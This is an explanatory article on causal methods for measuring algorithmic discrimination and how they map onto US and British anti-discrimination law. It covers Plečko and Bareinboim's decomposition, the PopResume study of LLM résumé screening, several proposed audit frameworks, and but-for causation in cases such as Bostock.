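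The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because the certificate raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 percentage points in both groups. If the increase depended on the group, statisticians would say that group and certificate interact. Suppose the employer hires only 30% of certificate holders from group 1, instead of 40%. The total effect is then −0.20, but the direct effect of −0.16 and the indirect effect of −0.06 sum to −0.22.

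The mismatch arises because both calculations start from group 0. For an exact split, the analyst must change the employer's treatment and the certificates one after the other, and the order affects the result. Changing the employer's treatment first gives a direct part of −0.16 and an indirect part of −0.04. Changing certificates first gives −0.14 and −0.06. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) recommends averaging the two orders, which here gives −0.15 and −0.05. An employer whose certificate requirement is job-related would prefer the order that attributes more of the gap to certificates, so the two sides should agree on a convention before anyone sees the results.

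### Causal Fairness Analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim wanted to give engineers and legal experts a common starting point. Their standard fairness model sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the decision Ŷ, the mediators W, and a set of confounders Z that the attribute does not influence. If A is race, W might include education and Z might include age. Differences between the groups can then arise in three ways:

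- A → Ŷ (direct)
- A → W → Ŷ (indirect)
- A ↔ Z → Ŷ, or A ↔ Z → W → Ŷ (spurious)

The double-headed arrow stands for an association that the model does not explain. For example, age and race may be associated in a dataset because of migration or birth rates, even though age does not cause race. The analyst does not need to work out the arrows within W or Z, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these do not affect the main effects. But she must assume that no hidden factor connects the four groups in other ways.

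The observed gap, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), is the sum of three parts:

Direct: P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

Indirect: P(Ŷ(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

Spurious: P(Ŷ(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 0)

The first two parts measure how the changes already described affect members of group 0. The third compares the people who actually belong to each group after the analyst has assigned everyone to group 1 in the model. Any remaining difference comes from a factor such as age. In the certificate example, the three parts are −0.10, −0.06 and zero.

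These parts can cancel out. In one invented case, women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test, but the women who apply are younger than the men, and younger people do worse. The indirect and spurious parts are 14 points each, in opposite directions, so there is no overall gap for a fairness metric to detect.

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the decomposition into a procedure they call the Fairness Cookbook. The analyst first tests whether the direct effect is zero, and if it is not, she reports evidence of disparate treatment. She then turns to disparate impact, for which she must be told which variables fall under business necessity. An indirect effect counts as evidence of disparate impact if the mediators do not fall under business necessity, and a spurious effect counts as evidence if the confounders do not.

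Direct effects can also cancel out in an average. A start-up might be 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. If half the applicants are young, the average direct effect is zero. Under the procedure, analysts who find no average direct effect therefore repeat the test within groups such as age bands.

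In a 2023 revision, Plečko and Bareinboim describe the two legal doctrines as the ends of a spectrum. The minimum requirement is that the protected attribute has no direct effect, and the strictest is that it has no effect at all. Business necessity determines where a particular case should fall between them.

They tried the procedure on 2018 Census data about US government employees, in which men earned an average of $14,000 a year more than women. They treated family status, education and job information as mediators. The direct effect was $9,980, plus or minus about $1,000, and the indirect effect was $5,126. They took the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, but it would also include the effect of any relevant factor missing from the data, such as how hard people bargained over their starting pay.

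### Statistical and predictive parity

Demographic parity and calibration generally conflict, because if one group actually has better outcomes, calibrated predictions will differ between the groups. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) call these standards statistical parity and predictive parity, respectively, and connect them through business necessity.

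Their rule applies to each path separately. If a path does not fall under business necessity, the protected attribute should have no effect on the prediction Ŷ along it. If it does, the attribute's effect on the prediction along that path should equal its effect on the real outcome Y. The rule leads to statistical parity when no path falls under business necessity and to predictive parity when every path does. Most cases will fall between the two.

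This test adds to the usual idea of a justified path by limiting how large the justified effect may be. Suppose the certificate is job-related, but differences in certificates account for only a two-point gap in actual job performance. If they produce a six-point gap in a program's predictions, the program exaggerates a legitimate difference and fails the test.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. They imagined a court that accepted differences due to age and sex but ruled out direct effects of race and effects through criminal records. The direct effect of race on actual reoffending was close to zero, while its direct effect on the program's predictions was about six points. The effect through criminal records added 7.7 points to the predictions for non-white defendants, compared with 5.1 points to their actual reoffending. They concluded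 that the program violated both legal doctrines. If the court had accepted criminal records as justified, it would have had to consider whether 7.7 points was too much given a real difference of 5.1.

The rule helps to choose between the two parities but does not make them compatible. It also depends on a good measure of the outcome, as do the bias-preserving metrics that Wachter and colleagues criticise. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a prediction that matches arrest records along a justified path will reproduce that bias.

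### Weak and strong business necessity

A program may give each applicant a reasonable score and still produce a large disparity when the employer applies a cut-off. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women. The company trains a program to predict those decisions from the applicant's sex alone, so every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If it then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it will hire all the men and none of the women.

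The cut-off's contribution for each person is the final decision, counted as 1 or 0, minus that person's score. For a man this is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for a woman it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The averages differ by 98 percentage points, which the cut-off adds to the original two-point gap in scores.

The same can happen along a justified path. Under what they call weak business necessity, the scores may reflect the real difference along the path, but the cut-off must not increase or reduce it. Strong business necessity places no limit on what the cut-off does. Suppose the employer in the certificate example uses the four hiring rates in the table as scores and hires everyone who scores at least 0.3. It then hires all certificate holders and nobody else, which means 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The direct effect disappears, but the indirect effect grows from six points to twenty. This increase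 would satisfy strong business necessity but violate the weak version.

The distinction is a proposal to regulators and is not in the text of Title VII. But an American claimant could make a similar argument by proposing a different cut-off as a less discriminatory alternative.

### Does the mapping match the law?

The direct effect is the part of the total effect that the listed mediators do not account for, so it can change when the analyst adds another mediator. Suppose a program makes the decisions in the certificate example. It is not given applicants' group membership, but it marks down people from certain postcodes. Among people with the certificate and among those without it, 20% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 live in those postcodes. The program selects 34% of certificate holders from those postcodes and 54% of certificate holders from elsewhere. For people without the certificate,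 the figures are 4% and 24%. These rates produce exactly the same table as before.

If the analyst leaves postcodes out of the graph, she will find a direct effect of −0.10 and, following the Cookbook, report evidence of disparate treatment. If she includes them, she will find no direct effect, and the whole ten-point gap will be an indirect effect through postcode. An American lawyer would probably treat the use of postcodes as a neutral rule with unequal effects, which the employer may try to justify.

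The lawyer would also ask why the employer used postcodes. If the purpose was to keep group 1 out, using them is disparate treatment, even though the graph has only an indirect path. Direct discrimination in British law does not require intent, so it is closer to the direct effect, but the result would still depend on which mediators the analyst had listed.

Disparate treatment claims are often about one person, but these effects are averages. In the original example, the employer rejects 60 of every 100 certificate holders from group 1. According to the model's equations, ten of those 60 would have got the job if the employer had treated them as members of group 0, but the records don't show which ten. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, except in trivial cases, analysts cannot calculate effects on individuals from such records, even with the correct causal graph. A direct effect can therefore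 support a claimant's case, but she will usually need other evidence about her own rejection.

In disparate impact cases, courts ask whether the employer's practice caused the disparity, which it can do even when the protected attribute has no effect on hiring. Suppose members of a religious minority happen to live mostly in a region with poor schools, and an employer requires a school diploma. Their religion did not cause their lack of diplomas, so its total effect on hiring is zero and the whole gap is spurious. The diploma requirement still excludes more of them, and they could challenge it. The Cookbook covers such cases by testing spurious effects, but an analyst who reported only the total effect would miss the disparity.

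In 2022, Plečko and Bareinboim connected disparate impact with indirect and spurious effects, but their later paper, *Mind the Gap*, says it may also cover direct effects. The later account fits American practice better, because claimants who cannot prove intent often rely on disparate impact.

A path can also include more than the employer's own practice. The six points that run through the certificate are the product of a 20-point gap between the groups in holding it and a 30-point advantage for those who do. The employer controls only the advantage. A court would consider whether the employer had good reason to give the certificate that much weight, and whether something else would serve as well. The Cookbook takes the answer to the first question as an input and has no step for the second.

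### PopResume

Language models that screen résumés are a useful test because researchers can control everything the models read. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, March 2026) tests whether such models favour people of a particular sex or race, and by which paths. Earlier studies often inserted names or other demographic details into otherwise fixed résumés. This breaks the ordinary connections between, say, sex and work experience, so researchers cannot use this method to estimate indirect effects.

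Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 fictional résumés for five occupations from American population statistics. They took sex, race, age, state and education from Census Bureau survey data on workers aged 18 to 44. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household study and drew names from official records according to sex, age and race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé, so that the wording would vary only with the profile.

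They divided the mediators in two. Education and experience formed the business necessity path, while name and state formed what they called the redlining path, after the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods. Let E(b, r) be the average score if a model treated everyone as a man, with b setting education and experience, and r setting name and state, to the values they would have for women (0) or men (1). The effect along each path is:

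Business necessity: ½[E(1, 1) − E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(0, 0)]

Redlining: ½[E(1, 1) − E(1, 0) + E(0, 1) − E(0, 0)]

Each formula averages over the two possible orders of change, and the results add up exactly to the indirect effect, even if the two kinds of mediator interact.

Four language models scored text résumés from 0 to 100 for their fit with a job description, and four models that can read images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photograph. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. Combining five occupations, three formats, four models per format and two protected attributes gave 120 cases.

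In 53 of these cases, both indirect paths had a statistically significant effect. In six others, only the business necessity path did, and in another six, only the redlining path did. None of those 12 cases had a direct effect. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in six cases, leaving no significant total effect. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases.

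Most surprisingly, Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without photographs, compared with about four expected by chance, even though the résumés in those cases did not state anyone's sex or race. They call this direct discrimination and suggest that the models inferred the protected attribute from other details.

However, a model that sees only a résumé can respond to sex or race only through something on the page. If the mediators had fully captured those details, the analysis should have found no direct effect. The researchers grouped variables with many possible values into broader categories before estimating the effects, which may have discarded some of what a first name reveals about sex. Part of the reported direct effect may therefore be an effect of names, which they would otherwise have assigned to the redlining path. This is the same problem as with postcodes,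 and a lawyer should not treat each of the 49 cases as a finding of disparate treatment.

The labels on the other two paths are also debatable. Yu and colleagues describe the redlining path as impermissible under Title VII, but an employer might have a good reason to prefer applicants from its own state. They acknowledge that the right classification depends on context and that other researchers could divide the variables differently. The counts also don't show how large the effects were, and with about 12,000 résumés per occupation, some may be very small.

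They also had no independent measure of each model's bias, so they could not check their estimates. They suggest building models with a known bias along a chosen path, such as a penalty for certain names, and testing whether the method recovers it.

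## What shared causal frameworks have been proposed for audits and court cases?

Dividing a gap into direct and indirect effects doesn't settle who should do the dividing or what a court or regulator should do with the result. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide this work. Some aim to let developers correct a biased program without breaking the law. Others aim to help courts decide whether a program caused harm, or to make firms commit to a causal graph before using the program.

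### Correcting bias with protected attributes

Developers who want to correct a biased program usually need to know people's sex or race, but decisions that take either into account are legally suspect in the United States. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) argues that causal inference can resolve this conflict. Anti-discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, and the Supreme Court also requires a causal connection in disparate impact cases. A developer who uses data on sex to cancel an unlawful effect of sex could therefore argue that this makes the program more neutral.

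Xiang describes a company that wants a program to help decide promotions. Its records show that managers promoted women much less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience. A data scientist models how the managers treated men and applies the model to the women's records to estimate which women they would have promoted by the same standard. She then trains the program on the corrected records. If managers had promoted 40% of the men with strong reviews but only 25% of the women with strong reviews, the corrected records would show 40% for both groups. The company uses sex to correct the data, but the finished program applies one rule to everyone.

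The company's lawyer would have to say exactly which past wrong the correction removes. Suppose a local government wants to adjust a program that predicts reoffending, because police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily than others. It would have to estimate what arrest rates would have been without the extra patrols. A court could then decide whether correcting for past policing is a strong enough reason to take race into account and, if so, whether the estimated rates are reasonable. Xiang expects courts to find this easier to accept than a demand for equal rates, which looks like racial balancing. But she expects them to be sceptical of developers who draw a causal graph and decide for themselves which paths are unfair, because that is a legal question.

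The correction in the promotion example addresses only one bias. If managers also gave women worse reviews for the same work, the model would use those reviews uncorrected, and the corrected records would still show too few promotions for women. A man denied promotion under the new program could also object that the company rewrote its records because of sex. When Xiang wrote, no court had ruled on a correction of this kind. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on university admissions has since given opponents of race-conscious corrections a stronger argument.

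### Matching causal measures to legal claims

Carey and Wu, who wrote the guide to statistical metrics, also wrote *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (2022), which lists 19 causal measures and suggests where some of them might fit in the law. Many of the measures require a structural causal model. Others use the potential outcomes framework, which compares the outcomes a person would have under different conditions. An analyst can use that framework without drawing a complete causal graph, but must still assume that there are no hidden confounders and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The second assumption fails if, for example, a loan officer becomes stricter after approving several applications in a row.

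Carey and Wu recommend potential outcomes for disparate treatment claims. Let Y(1) be the decision an applicant would receive as a woman and Y(0) the decision she or he would receive as a man. Two of the measures are:

Average effect on all applicants: E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Average effect on women: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

An employer might treat men and women alike except that it marks down women over 50, which lowers their chance of a job by 20 percentage points. Suppose equal numbers of each sex apply, and half of the women and a tenth of the men are over 50. The average effect of being female rather than male is then −6 points across all applicants, because 30% of them are over 50, and −10 points across the women. A claimant would prefer the second figure, which describes the people whom the employer actually disadvantaged.

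Another measure, equality of effort, might be easier to explain to a jury. It compares how much a woman would have to raise her test score to have, say, an 80% chance of admission with how much a similar man would have to raise his.

The guide links structural causal models to criminal law, where courts trace the chain of events from an act to a harm. If an attacker puts someone in hospital with minor injuries and the victim dies there from gross malpractice, the malpractice may break the chain between the attack and the death. Carey and Wu compare this to measuring an effect along chosen paths of a causal graph.

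The guide acknowledges that courts do not formally use either framework, so a lawyer presenting one of these measures would have to persuade the judge that it answers the legal question. It also concentrates on disparate treatment, on the ground that people often associate disparate impact with demographic parity. This focus leaves out a good deal, because disparate impact claims also depend on causation. The guide helps data scientists choose a measure but gives regulators no role.

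### Two but-for tests

In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua propose a full audit. They start from a comparison of how the two professions reason about causes:

| | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Model causes in order to predict, explain and intervene | Establish who is responsible for a harm |
| Tools | Structural causal models, potential outcomes | But-for test, proximate cause, standards of proof |
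| Evidence | Experimental or observational data | Testimony, documents, statistics and expert opinion, subject to rules of admissibility |
| Main question | Does changing X affect Y if other factors stay constant? | Would the harm have occurred without X, and is there a reasonable chain of causation? |
| Counterfactuals | Estimates from a formal model | Reconstructions from logic and expert judgement |
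| Assumptions | Explicit, such as a causal graph with no hidden confounders | Legal presumptions, such as foreseeability, which are often disputed |
| Result | A scientific finding or a fairer design | A judgment on liability and remedy |

Proximate cause, in the second row, is the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. The computer scientist's question in the table describes a direct effect because it holds other factors constant, but the audit uses the total effect, which lets the mediators change.

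The but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the alleged cause, is the main bridge between the two columns. Binkyte and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- **But for the protected attribute:** would the applicant have received the same decision if her sex or race had been different?
- **But for the algorithm:** would she have received the same decision if the employer had not used the program?

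The first version concerns discrimination against the applicant, and the second concerns the employer's responsibility for using the program. Binkyte and colleagues see courts moving towards the second in cases where nobody could inspect the software, but their main examples, *Pickett* and *Loomis*, are criminal cases and give little indication of how a court would treat a hiring program.

The two versions can give different answers. Suppose managers used to reject some women because of their sex, and the employer replaces the managers with a program that rejects the same women. One of these women would have got the job if she had been a man, so her sex affected the outcome. Replacing the managers with the program did not change the outcome, because they would have rejected her too.

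### Comparing the program with the managers

Binkyte and colleagues apply the second test by comparing the total effect of the protected attribute on past human decisions with its total effect on the program's decisions.

The data scientist needs a causal graph, the managers' past decisions and the applicants' protected attributes. She simulates the applicants twice, once as if they all belonged to group 0 and once as if they all belonged to group 1. Confounders keep their recorded values, while mediators such as work history change with the group. She runs both sets of applicants through a model of the managers' decisions and through the program. She only has to see the program's output, so the audit works even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

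The result falls into one of seven categories. The figures below are invented examples in percentage points, with negative numbers for a disadvantage to group 1:

| Category | Managers | Program | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | −10 | −10 | Reproduces the managers' disparity |
| Amplification | −10 | −15 | Increases it |
| Mitigation | −10 | −4 | Reduces it |
| Reversal | −10 | +4 | Turns it in the other direction |
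| Neutralisation | −10 | 0 | Removes it |
| Spurious disparity | 0 | −5 | Creates a new one |
| No disparity | 0 | 0 | Leaves things as they were |

Lawyers would use the category to argue about liability. According to Binkyte and colleagues, a match suggests the problem lies in the employer's wider practices. Amplification or a new disparity is a reason to examine how the vendor designed the program and how the employer used it. Reversal and neutralisation are harder to interpret because the program may be correcting an injustice or hiding one. Regulators or courts could authorise independent auditors to run the comparison on confidential data.

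The definitions require exact equality, but two estimates from real data will almost never be equal, and an estimated effect will almost never be exactly zero. An auditor would need a margin of error, and a court would have to decide how close a match must be, but the proposal includes neither a margin nor a threshold.

### The simulated employer

Binkyte and colleagues tried the audit on simulated hiring data. The protected attribute is political belief, with conservatives as group 0 and liberals as group 1. Title VII does not cover political belief, which stands in here for any attribute the law protects. The employer also considers applicants' socio-economic status, their hours of community service and whether they live in a city. Binkyte and colleagues treat community service as a criterion an employer could defend and residence as one it could not.

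The employer hires 28.9% of the liberals and 37.3% of the conservatives, a gap of 8.4 points. But the total effect of being liberal is slightly positive:

| Effect of being liberal | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct | −11.7 |
| Through community service | +13.5 |
| Through residence | +2.7 |
| Total | +2.7 |

In this simulation, the employer penalises liberals but rewards community service, which they do more of. Liberals are still hired less often overall because they tend to be poorer and the employer favours richer applicants. Binkyte and colleagues treat socio-economic status as a confounder, so they exclude its influence from the total effect. A court hearing a disparate impact claim might count that influence, because the employer chose to favour richer applicants and may have to justify that preference.

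The published equations for the data also contain a mistake. They generate political belief and socio-economic status independently, which would mean there was no confounding and the total effect equalled the raw gap, apart from chance. The reported figures require a correlation between belief and status, which appears in the accompanying text but not in the equations.

The three separate effects sum to +4.5 points, not +2.7, because the factors interact. The simulation uses logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of being hired. Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. A penalty that halves the odds lowers her chance to 25%, a loss of 15 points. An advantage that doubles the odds raises it to 57%, a gain of 17 points. Applied together, they leave her chance at 40%, although the separate effects sum to +2 points. In the same way, community service adds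 fewer points to the liberals' chance of being hired once the employer has penalised them for being liberal.

Binkyte and colleagues then audited four programs. The managers' total effect was +2.65 points in this part of the work, which used a slightly different method of estimation:

| Program | Inputs | Total effect | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Belief, status, service, residence | +2.65 | Match |
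| Proxy | Belief, residence | −8.42 | Reversal |
| Biased | Belief, residence, with an extra penalty for liberals | −21.87 | Reversal |
| Fair | Status, service | +8.11 | Amplification |

They present the proxy program as evidence that a program can harm a group through a stand-in variable without using the protected attribute. But the table's inputs come from their technical appendix, which contradicts the main text and shows that three of the four programs use political belief. Living in a city also slightly helps liberals in these data, so residence is unlikely to explain an eight-point penalty.

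The program's effect of −8.42 is almost identical to the original hiring gap of −8.4 because the program is given applicants' beliefs but not their socio-economic status or community service. It is trained on decisions in which managers hired fewer liberals, so it lowers liberals' scores. This turns a confounded association into a direct penalty, but it does not show discrimination by proxy.

### When advantages offset a penalty

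An employer could use the total effect of +2.7 points to argue that it does not disadvantage liberals. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in an employment case, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, which Black candidates failed more often than white ones. It then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed to remove any overall disadvantage, and argued that this "bottom line" was a defence.

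Under the bottom line defense, an employer argues that it isn't liable for a discriminatory exam if it promotes enough other Black candidates. *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990) reports that most federal courts that had considered this argument before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on it had accepted it, and that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines included it. The Supreme Court rejected it by five votes to four. Title VII protects "any individual" from losing opportunities because of race, so a Black candidate who fails a discriminatory exam can sue even if the employer promotes other Black candidates.

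The simulated employer presents the same problem. A liberal applicant who has done no community service suffers the penalty for being liberal, and the average advantage to liberals who volunteer does not help her.

*Teal* may not cover every program that combines several factors. The exam in *Teal* was a separate hurdle, but a program may combine everything into one score, and Title VII lets a court treat elements it cannot separate as a single practice. Even so, if belief were a protected attribute, the direct penalty would be strong evidence of disparate treatment, and the employer could not defend against that claim by pointing to the group's average result either.

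The audit would miss this penalty in the matched program, which uses the same formula as the managers and so penalises liberals just as they did. If the data scientist compared the direct effect and each indirect effect separately, as well as the total, she would find the 11.7-point penalty in both the managers' decisions and the program's.

A match could also give employers and vendors an undeserved excuse. American law does not usually excuse a discriminatory practice just because the previous one was equally bad. But a vendor might cite the match to blame the employer's past decisions, and the employer might blame the vendor for copying them.

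The amplification category has the opposite problem, because it can make an improvement look like a fault. The program called fair leaves out political belief and residence, which removes the direct penalty and raises the total advantage to liberals from 2.65 to 8.11 points. Binkyte and colleagues accept that this might be a correction or an overcorrection. The categories measure how far a program departs from the managers, who were biased, so they cannot show which departures are desirable. A conservative applicant could still challenge the program, and the employer would then have to defend the weight it gives to community service.

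Binkyte and colleagues have not yet validated the audit on real hiring records. They can check their answers in a simulation because they wrote its equations, but an auditor would have no correct answers to check against.

### Estimation error in British law

Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, avoid the need for a known causal graph. They analyse British law using decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A lender, for example, does not know whether an applicant will repay. It predicts the probability of each outcome y from her details x and chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

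Choose a to maximise Σ u(y, a) p̂(y | x)

Here u(y, a) is the value to the lender of taking action a when the outcome is y, and p̂(y | x) is the predicted probability. A protected attribute can influence the decision in two ways. The lender may value the same outcome differently for different groups, for example because it dislikes having members of one group as customers. It may also predict different risks for different groups. A difference in predictions could reflect a true difference in risk or an error in the model.

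Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the law should treat these cases differently. They define the estimation error ε as the predicted probability minus the true one. Let L stand for characteristics that the lender may legitimately consider, such as income and debts. Their standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for each protected group among people with the same legitimate characteristics:

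E[ε | A, L] = E[ε | L]

Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and debts, 10% of group 0 and 14% of group 1 would default. The table shows how four programs would fare:

| | Predicted for group 0 | Predicted for group 1 | Errors | Parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 12% | 16% | +2 and +2 | Yes |
| Program 2 | 12% | 21% | +2 and +7 | No |
| Program 3 | 12% | 12% | +2 and −2 | No |
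| Program 4 | 30% | 34% | +20 and +20 | Yes |

Only the third program satisfies conditional demographic parity, which here requires equal predictions. This standard and conditional estimation parity agree when the groups' true risks are equal. The fourth program satisfies conditional estimation parity but is very inaccurate, so Sargeant and Magnusson also tell developers to make the overall error as small as they reasonably can.

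Nobody observes an individual's true probability of default. A lender could still compare each group's average prediction with the share of that group that defaulted, but it would have no repayment records for the people it turned away. If the records are biased or out of date, a program could appear accurate and still be unfair.

Accuracy is also no defence to most claims of direct discrimination in Britain. Insurers, for example, may no longer set premiums by sex, even when sex predicts risk. The same applies to what courts consider an exact proxy, such as the state retirement age when it differed for men and women. Parliament has made some exceptions, including one for age in financial services. Conditional estimation parity is therefore more useful for indirect discrimination, which a lender may be able to justify.

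Under this approach, the data scientist measures and reduces the error, and the lawyer decides whether the prediction target and the inputs are legitimate. If they cannot justify a remaining disparity, they should add better information or not use the program. Sargeant and Magnusson deliberately set no numerical threshold, which leaves courts free to consider context but gives regulators no simple rule to enforce.

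The lawyer's task still involves causal reasoning. A postcode is a legitimate input for flood insurance because it reflects how close a house is to water, but it has no bearing on a student's merit. A lawyer can make this distinction without drawing a causal graph, but it depends on a belief about what causes floods and what makes a good student.

Sargeant and Magnusson apply their analysis to a 2018 decision by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had rejected a man's application for credit to pay for online purchases, using a score based on his sex, first language, age and place of residence, without looking into his income. The tribunal accepted that banks may assess creditworthiness but held that this bank should have examined the man's own finances, such as his income, debts and employment. It banned the practice and threatened the bank with a fine if it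 continued.

The evidence showed that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The but-for test needed no causal graph because sex was an input, so anyone with the scoring formula could change it and recalculate the score. The test is harder to apply when a program instead uses other details that correlate with sex.

The case is a weaker illustration of conditional estimation parity. Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the bank violated it because the program scored Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers even after accounting for other variables. But under their definition, unequal scores do not prove unequal errors. Proving that would also require knowing whether the two groups' true risks differed.

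### Committing to a causal graph in advance

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders, employers and similar institutions publish a causal graph before they use a program. The graph would label each path from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden. Publishing it early matters because a firm that draws its graph only after someone complains can choose one that makes it look innocent.

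The data scientist would then calculate the Causal Harm Rate, the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only:

CHR = (number of people whose decision changes) / (total number of people)

If switching applicants' sex along the forbidden paths changed 30 of 1,000 decisions, the rate would be 0.03, which is below the 0.05 limit for compliance that Kareem and Çeliktaş use in their tests.

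The program would also produce a signed digital record of each decision. The record would include the applicant's details, the prediction, an estimate of how much each path contributed, an explanation of what would have changed the result, and a code that identifies the published graph. The records would be linked in a log so that later tampering could be detected. A regulator could check any decision against the graph in force at the time, and a lawyer could hold the firm to that graph. In a test on a 14-core computer, the system produced about 4,120 records a second, so speed should not be a serious obstacle.

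Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose overall characteristics matched statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. Two experts drew the causal graph and decided which arrows were acceptable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.81 on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which to allow. The results for four simulated lenders were:

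| Lender | Men approved | Women approved | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added bias | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.012 |
| Sex matters only through allowed paths | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.430 |
| Penalty for applicants over 55 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 0.386 |

The second lender approves fewer women, so demographic parity would flag it. The Causal Harm Rate does not, because the experts allowed the causal paths that produce the gap. The rate rises sharply when the lender penalises women directly, and in that case it stays above the limit even when Kareem and Çeliktaş add a strong hidden confounder.

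The fourth result is puzzling. Kareem and Çeliktaş describe age as a proxy for sex, but in their published equations age does not depend on sex. Changing an applicant's sex should therefore have no effect through age, and the Causal Harm Rate should be close to zero. The result is poor evidence that the measure can detect discrimination by proxy.

They also applied the measure to 1,000 real records from a German credit dataset. The Causal Harm Rate was 0.204, while the difference in approval rates between men and women was 0.087. They conclude that ordinary fairness metrics understate the harm, but the two numbers measure different things. If changing sex would help ten applicants and hurt ten others, the Causal Harm Rate would include all twenty, while the changes would cancel out in a comparison of approval rates. The calculation also assumes that sex directly affects the decision and that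 none of this effect comes from relevant factors missing from the data.

In their most revealing test, Kareem and Çeliktaş deliberately used a wrong graph, removing the direct arrow from sex to the decision. The rate for the lender that penalised women fell from 0.430 to 0.012, well below the limit, even though the lender's decisions had not changed. Digital signatures would not detect a graph that was wrong from the start, because they would prove only that the lender had not altered it since publication.

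A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every graph to include a direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. In the tests, adding an unnecessary arrow changed the rate only from 0.430 to 0.445. But a lender could still label a questionable path, such as one through postcodes, as allowed. The regulator would have to review those labels before the lender began using the program, because the Causal Harm Rate excludes any path labelled as allowed.

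## Do courts and statisticians mean the same thing by "cause"?

The audits and published graphs proposed so far all depend on a legal test of causation matching something an analyst can calculate. But the law has several such tests, which concern different causes and effects and can give different answers in the same case.

In disparate treatment and direct discrimination cases, the court considers whether race or sex caused a decision. In disparate impact and indirect discrimination cases, it considers whether an employer's practice caused a disparity between groups. Suppose the program that selected 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women first gives everyone a timed test, which 600 men and 400 women pass, and then uses CVs to select half of those who passed. Changing a woman's sex but not her answers or her CV would make no difference, so she has no evidence of disparate treatment. But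 the test did cause the disparity. If men and women have equally good CVs, a program that filled the same 500 places from CVs alone would have selected 250 of each.

Conversely, a manager may reject one woman because of her sex at a company whose practices produce no disparity.

### The but-for test

The usual American test of whether sex caused a decision is the but-for test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees, and described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes. The Court's example was a car crash that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. So an employer cannot escape liability just by naming another factor that also mattered.

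In the notation of causal models, this is a counterfactual about one person. Let w stand for all the facts that stay the same. Being a woman (A = 1) is a but-for cause of an applicant's rejection if:

Ŷ(1, w) = 0 and Ŷ(0, w) = 1

The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about what to hold fixed when imagining an employee of the other sex. Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men. The majority changed his sex but kept his attraction to men, so it compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. Justice Alito argued in dissent that the comparison should keep the employee's homosexuality and so be with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. A causal model would not have settled this disagreement, because the analyst has to decide what to hold fixed before calculating anything.

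The test also affects which cases get started. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a company owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen sued under an 1866 law that guarantees equal rights to make contracts, alleging that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. An appeals court held that race needed only to have played some role in the refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and required the claimant to allege but-for causation at the outset and prove it later. The claimant must make that allegation before seeing the other side's records.

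Since most statistical estimates are averages, the nearest quantity an analyst can offer a single claimant is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the probability of necessity. For a rejected member of group 1, it is the chance that the employer would have hired her as a member of group 0, with the other facts unchanged:

PN = P(Ŷ(0, w) = 1 | A = 1, W = w, Ŷ = 0)

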